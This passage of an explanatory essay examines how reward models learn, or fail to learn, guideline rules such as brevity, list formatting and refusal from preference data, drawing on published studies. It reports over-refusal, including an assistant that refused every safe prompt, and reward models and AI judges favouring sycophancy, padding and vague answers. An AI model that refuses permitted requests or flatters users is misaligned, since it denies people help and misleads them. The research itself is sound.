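The brevity rule applies so widely that it could save far more than either, even if annotators misjudge a quarter of the cases. But it competes with word count. Suppose the suitably brief answer is also the shorter one in 90% of the pairs.

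| Feature | Informative comparisons | Labels in its favour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| List rule | 30,000 | 55% | 217 bits |
| Pharmacist rule | 20 | 70% | 2.4 bits |
| Brevity rule as written | 60,000 | 60% | 1,740 bits |
| Shorter answer is better | 60,000 | 58% | 1,110 bits |

Word count alone achieves nearly two thirds of the saving. The rule as written is worth learning only if describing it takes at most about 630 bits more than describing word count, and describing what every kind of question needs may take a great many bits. With careful annotators, who would favour the suitably brief answer 70% of the time, the limit would be about 2,600 bits. Errors in a quarter of the judgments therefore shrink the rule's weight and also remove about three quarters of the incentive to learn the rule instead of word count.

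A reward model may simplify the pharmacist rule by dropping its condition. "Mention a pharmacist" takes fewer bits to encode than "mention a pharmacist when a child's dose comes up", and both versions predict the labels equally well if no comparison on another subject pairs a response that mentions a pharmacist with one that doesn't.

No training program carries out this calculation, and Marty and colleagues tested only small image tasks in which each candidate model used a separate feature. They acknowledge that real tasks involve many weakly predictive features that interact. The break-even figures are best read as a guide to which quantities matter: how often a rule decides a label, how consistently it does so, and how many of those labels a simpler feature can also predict.

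### Equal data, unequal results

Scarcity is not the only obstacle, so giving every rule the same number of comparisons would not solve the problem. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested a version of this equal split on image classification. They combined an easy task, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, such as telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, and used the same number of pictures for each.

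Networks trained on one task at a time were less accurate on the hard one. When Bell and Sagun trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on both tasks together, the accuracy gap grew by an average factor of 1.19 (± 0.12). The gap remained on new pictures even after the network classified every training picture in both tasks correctly. The increase is modest, and most of the gap was already there when the tasks were trained separately. The increase also depended on the network's design. An older, weaker network narrowed the gap, and making ResNet-18 wider nearly eliminated the increase.

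Stopping early made the amplification worse because it peaked early in training. This is relevant to reward models, which developers often train for only one pass through the data.

Bell and Sagun could not predict from the data alone which tasks would be hard for a network. For example, the distance between the average pictures of two categories explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. When they trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, using 1.6 times as many pictures of a disadvantaged group narrowed the gap between groups more than showing the existing pictures of that group twice as often. A company could similarly collect extra comparisons for the rules its reward model failed to learn, but it would have to train the model and test it on each rule to identify them. For the brevity rule, the extra labels would also have to be better than the old ones.

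### What reward models memorize

The experiments described so far used numbers and pictures. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for similar effects in reward models trained on human preferences. They used the PRISM dataset, which has 57,900 pairs of answers, and an English-language part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000. Their reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model with about a billion parameters.

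For each dataset, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of them, and all the pairs from one user stayed together. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the reward models gave to the user's choice when the pair was in their training data with the average when it wasn't. A large difference means that the models got the pair right only by memorizing it. The researchers also described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, added what the datasets recorded about users and models, and estimated how well each property predicted the results.

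The reward models predicted most pairs well even without training on them. Memorization was strongest for pairs in which users had a clear favourite. In PRISM, users rate every answer from 1 to 100, and the wider the gap between two ratings, the more confidently the models ranked the pair if they had trained on it. On other pairs, a wide gap made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would handle the clear cases with general rules and memorize only the close ones.

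This result is somewhat surprising, because the Bradley–Terry gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident about a pair. The training loss for PRISM included the users' rating gaps, which may partly explain the pattern there. Community Alignment has no such ratings and its loss had no such term, but a gap estimated from other users' judgments was a dominant predictor there too. Another possible reason is that when pairs are close, similar answers may win in one conversation and lose in the next, so their effects on the parameters largely cancel out, whereas those of clear preferences add up. This would most affect judgment-heavy rules, because they produce many of the close and contested pairs.

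The reward models also learned accidental patterns that came from how researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models had learned to recognize the style of models that users generally liked. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually popular model lost, and had to memorize such pairs to get them right. This shortcut wasn't available in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the answers, but performance on unseen pairs there dropped sharply for users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and they didn't differ from the rest in their English or their topics.

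The last pattern closely resembles the exceptions in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. Users generally preferred longer and more complex answers, and the reward models applied this tendency to unseen pairs even where it was inappropriate. When the simpler answer had won, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had trained on it. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized group of pairs contained winning answers that were very short, sometimes a single word. A reward model could have learned something like the brevity rule from these comparisons, but the models fitted the labels and still scored longer answers higher elsewhere. Low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned such a rule.

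Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and reached the same conclusions, but they don't claim that these hold for models above ten billion. They trained each model for three passes through the data to study memorization, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass. The individual estimates of how well each unseen pair would have done are also noisy, because they rely on only five models. The measured properties explained 39% of the variation in memorization for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment. The researchers present their results as associations, which don't establish what caused the reward models' scores. The users in both datasets also weren't applying a company's guideline. Trained annotators with written rules might produce more consistent labels, and training on those labels might push a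 reward model more strongly to learn the exceptions.

### Whether pretraining removes the problem

One objection is that a reward model doesn't have to learn what a pharmacist or a grieving person is, because it starts from a language model that has already read about both. The comparisons may only need to attach a score to a concept it already has, and a few examples could be enough for that. The theory of Marty and colleagues partly supports this objection. They note that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, which makes them worth using with less data.

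The available evidence suggests this advantage has limits. Verhoeven and colleagues trained models that had all gone through Llama's pretraining, yet simple heuristics still governed their scores on unseen pairs. Tripling the number of parameters barely improved those scores. Bell and Sagun trained a single new layer on top of an image network already trained on a large public collection, and accuracy on household objects from the poorest homes still fell further behind than separate training would have predicted. However, both results come from small models, and a much larger language model may have learned far better concepts.

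Du tested more directly whether a neglected feature is still available inside a network. After training on the photographs with misleading digits, the network classified 49% of freely combined images correctly. Retraining only its last layer on such images raised this to 68%, recovering about half of the gap to the 88% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. The layer below kept the distinction between vehicles and animals almost intact, but lacked much of the finer distinction between cats and dogs, or cars and trucks. A language model pretrained on varied text should lose less than this, because its concepts don't come from the biased data.

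Pretraining supplies the simple features as well, however. A language model also represents length, formatting, politeness and tone, and the comparisons have to single out the right concept from all of these. If a thousand concepts are equally available at the start, picking one of them takes about 10 bits. The number of informative comparisons that save this much depends heavily on how consistent the labels are:

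| Labels favouring the rule | Informative comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 70% | 84 |
| 60% | 343 |
| 55% | 1,380 |

The objection is therefore strongest for rare rules that annotators can check easily and apply without exception. If the pharmacist sentence won every time, its 20 comparisons would be plenty. A separate classifier trained on examples of that one rule might need just as few, since no other rule would affect its labels. At the 70% win rate assumed so far, 20 comparisons are too few, but a company could easily write another hundred. The grief rule is harder to learn. At a 60% win rate, it needs 343 informative comparisons, and the company has only 20. Even that estimate assumes that the language model already has a single concept for an error that a grieving person needs to know about.

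## Length and formatting in reward models

The brevity rule, "write no more than the question needs", sometimes favours the longer answer, because the shorter one may leave out something the user needs. Annotators who apply the rule perfectly can therefore produce data in which longer answers usually win. A reward model trained on those labels may learn that longer is better and score padded answers above concise ones. This tendency to score longer answers higher at equal quality is called length bias.

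### How a brevity rule can reward length

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, the question needs the extra text in 60 pairs, and the extra text is padding in the other 40. Careful annotators choose the longer answer only in the first 60. A reward model that uses only length gives longer answers a weight of 0.41, the log-odds of 60%, and ranks all 40 padded pairs wrongly. If the annotators mistake padding for thoroughness in a quarter of the padded pairs, they choose the longer answer 70 times and the weight rises to 0.85.

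The earlier calculation for the brevity rule assumed that most violations were answers that said too much, so the shorter answer won 58% of the time. In public datasets, longer answers tend to win. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the longer answer won in 58% of their test pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, according to Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 is the judge, winning answers averaged 325 words and losing ones 239.

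These averages are equally consistent with annotators rewarding needed detail and with annotators liking padding, so they don't show that anyone broke a brevity rule. A reward model has to distinguish these two preferences using the same labels.

### Length-only rewards in 2023

Two papers from 2023 traced a preference for longer answers from the labels to the assistant. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data and found that scores rose strongly with length. They attributed this partly to annotators who tend to prefer longer answers.

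Their correction deliberately used simplicity bias. They trained a reward model with seven billion parameters alongside a much smaller one, and fitted their combined output to the labels. The small model had a higher learning rate and received inputs blurred with random noise, so it could learn little beyond crude features such as length. Because the small model already accounted for the effect of length, less of that effect was left for the large model to learn. The researchers then discarded the small model and used the large one to train the assistant. The large model's scores were spread more evenly across lengths.

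In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained assistants on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences about conversations. To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges (tokens are the word fragments that language models read) and measured how much the reward rose within each group. If training had improved answers without lengthening them, all of the gain in reward would have appeared within the groups.

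They also replaced the reward model with a formula that sees only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each assistant's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after standard training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
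| Share of the reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement. On WebGPT it did so with answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from standard training.

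The simulated annotators may have had a length bias, but the last row suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the formula, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the assistant had to reach the target length by becoming more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. So rewarding length led to somewhat better answers, and this judge could detect little further improvement from the learned reward models.

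The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They rebalanced the training data so that shorter answers won as often as longer ones, with similar differences in length. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had learned almost nothing from those labels apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the winner in training. A form of data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without loss of accuracy.

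### Padding, jargon and flattery

Correlations in ordinary data can't show whether a reward model scores length itself or the content that usually comes with it. To address this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

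To make a pair for length, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and change nothing else, then shorten the result. They compared the lengthened answer with the re-shortened one rather than the original, so that both had been rewritten and any side effects would largely cancel. They did the same for the other features, with 100 questions each. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided.

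The researchers tested four reward models on the same pairs. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. For each feature, the researchers measured how often the reward models and the human majority chose the altered answer, and how often the two disagreed on the same pair.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
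|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon and lowest for structure, at around 15%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These too favoured the altered answers more than people did, and chose the sycophantic ones 75% to 85% of the time.

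The reward models learned something like the fictional guideline's list rule correctly, since people also liked lists, but they learned its brevity rule backwards. People chose longer answers in much of the ordinary data, but when a rewrite was meant to add only length, they usually chose the shorter version. We would expect this if annotators value needed detail and dislike padding.

However, the human annotators often disagreed about length. The published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 42% of the structure pairs. The rewriting was also imperfect. In the published example, the longer answer about exercise adds some facts but is much harder to read, so a person might reject it for its style.

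The researchers looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the training comparisons. An answer with a list or similar structure won 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and an answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model can exploit such an imbalance, and the models exaggerated it. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 when reward models judged the altered pairs and −0.12 when people did.

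This explanation fits jargon better than length. For length, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as on the altered pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer answer. The sample therefore doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favour length. The preference may come from the language models they started from, or from content that tends to accompany length. The 2023 RLCD result supports this, since balancing the lengths there left most of the correlation in place.

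To correct the habits, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o write it into the losing answer, and kept the label, so the answer with the feature lost. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people |
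|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The correction clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. It may have made the reward models worse on structure, because their preferences about lists already matched people's and the new pairs trained them to prefer responses without lists.

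For length, the reward models chose the padded answer less often, but the fall in disagreement is too small to distinguish from zero and no larger than random switching would produce. If the reward models had switched to the shorter answer in a random 15.2% of pairs, about two thirds of the switches would have matched the human majority and one third would have gone against it, so disagreement would have fallen by about 5 points. There is therefore no sign that the reward models learned which long answers were too long.

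Bharadwaj and colleagues presented this work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied that year also tended to score longer answers higher. Researchers had known about length bias for at least three years and had published many corrections for it, but training on comparisons still produced it.

### How few examples a format needs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much data it takes to give a reward model a preference for a format. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled, and removed every pair that contained the format. Then they added a few pairs in which the two answers had the same text but only one used the format, such as a list, and they always marked that one as better. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same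 kind. A reward model with no preference for the format should choose each version about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | List preferred | Bold text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not tested |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to turn indifference to lists into a strong preference for them. This agrees with the previous section's estimate that ten perfectly consistent comparisons could identify one concept among a thousand. The pairs were also unusually easy to learn from, because only the list could explain the label. The researchers had removed all other lists from the data, so no other comparison contradicted these pairs. In ordinary data, where answers with lists win some comparisons and lose others, a hundred extra pairs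 would have less effect.

A reward model can thus learn a simple feature that appears in very few training pairs, as long as the labels are consistent. This is promising for the pharmacist rule, because a company could easily write a hundred consistent pairs for it. However, the added lists had no condition attached, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model can learn when a format is appropriate from so few pairs.

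The same arithmetic applies to preferences that nobody intended. A hundred labels from an annotator who likes bold text, or from an AI judge with the same preference, could noticeably affect a reward model if little else in the data counteracted them. Zhang and colleagues found such preferences in many existing reward models and AI judges. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of their test pairs. FsfairX, a public reward model, chose lists 68.5% of the time, and this rose to 84% after other researchers retrained it to remove several biases.

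A brevity rule is much harder to add this way. The editor has to decide for each question whether the extra sentence is padding, and the longer answer has to win in some pairs. A hundred pairs in which the shorter answer always wins would teach the reward model to prefer shorter answers even when the extra sentence is useful.

Removing a format preference was harder than creating one. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57% of the training data. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral about both formats, but its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Another method kept all the data and trained the reward model to produce two outputs whose sum fit the labels. Training penalized one output for correlating with the number of list items or bold words and rewarded the other for doing so. Bold text is so rare that many training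 batches contained none, which made the penalty erratic, so the researchers grouped pairs with formatting together and applied the penalty only to them. The preference for bold text then fell from 89% to 50.5% and that for lists from 92.5% to 53%, without loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions.

Whether neutrality about lists improves a reward model depends on the guideline. The list rule calls for numbered lists for steps and doesn't cover lists elsewhere. A reward model that is neutral about lists on every prompt has lost its bias, but it also no longer favors numbered lists for steps.

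### Reward models trained on half an answer

Length and format are visible early in an answer, or at least easy to guess from its opening. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of an answer a reward model needs. They cut both answers in every training pair to the same percentage of their length, kept the original label, and trained reward models with two billion parameters on what was left. Accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

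| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Reward models trained on half of each answer did about as well overall as those trained on full answers, with some exceptions. The Skywork model's accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 80.7% to 73.2% when it was trained on only the first halves. The RLHFlow model gained six points overall because its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. That increase is so large that the training on full answers may have gone badly.

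In separate tests on UltraFeedback's four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, following instructions and truthfulness), average accuracy was 88% with full answers, 88.3% with the first half of each answer and 70.5% with the first tenth.

An annotator can often tell which of two answers is better after a few lines, since a wrong answer or an unhelpful refusal is usually obvious at once. But Qi and colleagues cut a percentage of each answer, so differences in length survived. Half of a 400-token answer is still five times as long as half of an 80-token one. Such a cut has little effect on a reward model that favors longer answers, lists or a confident opening. Cutting every answer after the same number of tokens would have separated these explanations.

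The pharmacist sentence usually comes at the end of an answer, after the dose. If a reward model were trained on first halves, that sentence would usually be missing from its training data, and the benchmark would not measure the loss. Padding often comes late too, in a closing summary or an offer of further help. Half an answer can show that the text was long but not whether the ending was necessary, so the reward model could learn about length in general but very little about the brevity rule.

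The experiments show that the openings of answers are enough for a reward model to reach the usual accuracy, but not whether a model trained on full answers ignores the endings. They do suggest that a rule about endings has little influence on the training loss, because most labels can already be predicted from the opening. A developer who cares about such a rule could test it directly with pairs that differ only in the last sentence. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened data may improve the metrics while moving models further from what people value.

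### Fitting the length curve

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed number of points per token from the score, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how the bias varies with length and removed it, in three stages.

They first trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, without correcting for length bias. They then trained a small network that took only an answer's length and output a number that correlated as closely as possible with the reward model's score. The resulting curve of score against length rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly for very long answers. A fixed penalty per token is therefore too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

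In the last stage they trained the reward model further on a combined loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation between the score and the curve|

The extra term is zero when the score no longer follows the curve. The reward model's dependence on length changes during training, so the researchers alternated every eight steps between updating the model and refitting the curve.

The method was tested separately on pairs in which the longer answer had won and pairs in which the shorter one had. A reward model that always ranked the longer answer higher would score 100% on the first group, 0% on the second, and 58% overall.

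| | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, curve removed | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary training | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, curve removed | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Before the correction, the reward model built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, did worse than guessing on comparisons where the shorter answer had won. A reward model would have to learn to penalize padding from these comparisons. The correction raised the Gemma model's accuracy on them by 19 points. Overall accuracy barely changed in either case, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed both the bias and its correction.

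When the corrected reward models picked the best of eight answers, the average length also fell, from 148 to 125 tokens with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma. GPT-4 compared these answers with the assistant's answers before any selection. After a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's length bias, the win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. Assistants trained on the corrected reward models' choices improved by two to four points on the same measure.

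The shift in accuracy between the two groups of pairs shows that training with the extra term changed how the reward model ranks answers. A lower correlation alone would not show this, because the model could achieve it without changing any rankings, by giving a lower score to every answer on prompts that tend to get long ones.

### Making scores independent of length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) defined an unbiased reward model as one whose score would stay the same if only an answer's length changed, a property they call counterfactual invariance. They considered it very hard to change length alone, so they didn't train on rewrites as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Instead, they used a consequence of the definition that can be checked without rewrites. If length has no effect on the score, short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores.

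The method sorts answers into bins by length and compares the distribution of scores in every pair of bins. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It searches a class of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two bins, and squares that difference. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Training then minimizes

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × sum of the discrepancies over all pairs of bins

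where λ sets how much independence from length matters compared with fitting the labels. Unlike a correlation, the discrepancy also reacts when scores in two bins have the same average but a different spread.

A variant applies the penalty separately to winning and losing answers, so it penalizes a link between length and score only within each group. Longer answers can still score higher on average if they win more often.

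To test the method on length, Wang and colleagues trained assistants with eight billion parameters on the Alpaca dataset, with many settings of λ and the reinforcement learning. Both versions reached better combinations of win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, larger values of λ moved shorter answers up the ranking.

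An experiment on flattery shows how the two versions of the penalty differ. In 80% of the training pairs, the winning answer began with a phrase telling the user that they were right, and in the other 20% the losing answer did. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the assistant used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The basic penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the variant that treats winners and losers separately reduced it to 19.8%.

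The researchers acknowledge that counterfactual invariance requires equal distributions, but equal distributions don't guarantee it. A reward model could score padding too high on some prompts and useful detail too low on others, and the distributions would still match if the two errors balanced.

### Whether the brevity rule comes back

A reward model without length bias doesn't necessarily follow the brevity rule. The difference shows when one adds text to a short answer, which may be padding or something the question needs:

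| What the reward model has learned | Score after adding padding | Score after adding needed detail |
|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | Rises | Rises |
| Length doesn't matter | Stays the same | Rises |
| Shorter is better | Falls | Falls, unless the detail outweighs the length |
| Brevity rule | Falls | Rises |

The second row shows counterfactual invariance to length, taken literally. Needed detail still affects the score because it is content, but padding does not. Training on such a score gives an assistant no incentive to start rambling or to stop. This would be the right result for a guideline that doesn't address length, but it is only half of what the company wanted from the brevity rule.

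In practice the penalties are less strict than the definition, and a reward model could satisfy them while following the rule. It could lower scores for padding on simple questions and raise them for detail on difficult ones, so that the two effects cancel on average. The version of the penalty that treats winners and losers separately fits the rule best. In the 100 comparisons at the start of this section, careful annotators preferred the longer answer 60 times, and a reward model that gave every winner one score and every loser a lower one would incur no penalty. A penalty on the overall correlation would penalize the same reward model because its scores rise slightly with length, though for a good reason. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal correlation may not be zero, since people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

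None of the penalties provides information about what a question needs, though. That information still has to come from the labels, and annotators disagree most when labeling for the brevity rule. Removing length bias can help indirectly, because when a reward model can no longer use length to predict the labels, learning to distinguish padding from detail improves its predictions more. On WebGPT, however, balancing the lengths left a reward model that was barely better than chance, so the dataset contained either little else to learn or too little data to learn it from.

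The published results fit either outcome. Zhao and colleagues' reward model improved on pairs where the shorter answer won, which could mean that it started to recognize padding. It could equally have stopped adding points for length and now judge those pairs on correctness and tone, which would also even out its accuracy between the two groups. Wang and colleagues show that shorter answers moved up the ranking, but not that they moved up on the questions that called for them.

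Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to a direct test with their altered pairs. The corrected reward models chose padded answers less often, but they did not agree measurably better with people about which answers were padded. The lengthened answer lost in every new training pair, so the pairs included no example of useful length. Zhao and colleagues review a method by Bu and others (2025) that analyses the prompt and then adjusts the reward to suit it, which is closer to the rule as written.

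A company could test whether its reward model has learned the brevity rule by editing two sets of good answers. It would add a redundant paragraph to answers to simple questions and remove a necessary step from answers to difficult ones. A reward model that has learned the rule would score the edited answers lower in both sets, while one that merely ignores length would do so only when a step is missing.

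## Refusal rules and where they stop applying

Suppose the company adds a fifth rule to the fictional guideline: refuse requests for help with a crime, briefly and without lecturing the user. Like the brevity rule, it calls for opposite behaviour on different prompts. A reward model that has learned "refusing is better" will correctly score a refusal higher when a user asks how to steal a car, but it will also score a refusal higher when a user asks how to steal a base in baseball.

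A refusal rule requires the assistant to recognize requests in the forbidden category, refuse them in the right style, and answer requests that merely resemble them. The style can mostly be checked from the text of the reply, since anyone can see whether it contains an apology or a lecture. Deciding where the category ends takes a lot of judgment. An assistant should summarize a news report about a burglary and refuse to plan a burglary, but a novelist may ask for something in between.

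*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal as rejecting benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Training a model to reject more harmful prompts can make it reject more of these benign ones too. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. But companies disagree about which requests are benign, so for any one company over-refusal means refusing a request that its own guideline says to answer.

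### An assistant that refused every safe prompt

The best-documented case is a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). It assigns each kind of request to one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges their emotional state. The third type is compliance, which applies to everything else, including boundary requests such as classifying a hateful text or writing a story in which a character dies by suicide.

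The annotators had detailed guidelines and several months' experience with similar prompts. They sampled four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. On a prompt that called for a hard refusal, a perfect refusal got a 7, a wordy one got less, and a reply with disallowed content got a 1. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. For the rest, annotators compared answers only for helpfulness, on prompts with no unsafe requests.

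The first assistant trained on this data got a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the choice of replies. They had asked annotators for diverse replies but hadn't said how many safe prompts should have a refusal among their replies, and only about a third did. The data therefore contained three times as many refusals ranked high as ranked low.

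This could have happened even if every rating was correct. Under the guideline, refusing a safe prompt was bad, but two thirds of the safe prompts had no refusal to mark down, so the reward model couldn't learn that part of the rule from those comparisons. Safety data was only a small share of the total, but that didn't limit the damage, presumably because few helpfulness comparisons contained refusals that could have contradicted the safety data.

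On safe prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. This was enough to encourage constant refusal, because a refusal is easy to write and scores high on harmful prompts, while an attempted answer may turn out badly.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one imperfect reply to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The reward model trained on the corrected data scored refusals of safe prompts lower, and the new assistant no longer refused everything.

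### How the balance of refusals sets the default

A simple calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose a reward model has only one cue about whether to prefer a refusal, such as the word "steal" in the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap between the scores of a refusal and an answer settles at the log-odds that the refusal wins among training comparisons with that cue:

gap = ln(refusals that win / refusals that lose) + ln(c)

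The ratio c is the share of winning refusals whose prompts contain the cue, divided by the same share for losing refusals, across the whole dataset. A positive gap means the reward model scores the refusal higher.

| Winning refusals per losing refusal | c = ½ | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.41 | +1.10 | +1.79 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 0 | +0.69 |
| ⅓ | −1.79 | −1.10 | −0.41 |

When the reward model can't distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, the ratio of winning to losing refusals in the comparison data determines whether it errs toward refusing or answering. With three winning refusals for each losing one, it scores refusals higher even when the cue is twice as common in safe prompts, and with the opposite ratio it scores answers higher even when the cue is twice as common in harmful prompts.

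The repair roughly moved OpenAI's data from the top row to the middle one. The training set had 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal and the same number that called for an answer. With a comparison in which a refusal lost on every safe prompt, refusals won and lost about equally often. But changing the balance adds the same amount to every gap for a given row, so it can't help a reward model distinguish stealing a car from stealing a base. The model needs a better cue than the word "steal", and comparisons in which that cue and the word favor different responses.

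The balance of prompts during reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to those it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The model wrote soft refusals in poor style when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones. Adding soft-refusal prompts until the numbers were equal improved the style without hurting the other safety measures.

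### Computing a reward from written rules

Mu and colleagues developed an alternative in which the rules don't have to be learned from annotators' comparisons. They broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model acting as a grader is given the prompt, the reply and a description of the proposition, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is a feature, written φ. Other features estimate whether the reply belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed, by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results. Replies to prompts that call for a hard refusal have 20 features in all.

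The reward is a weighted sum of these features, added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

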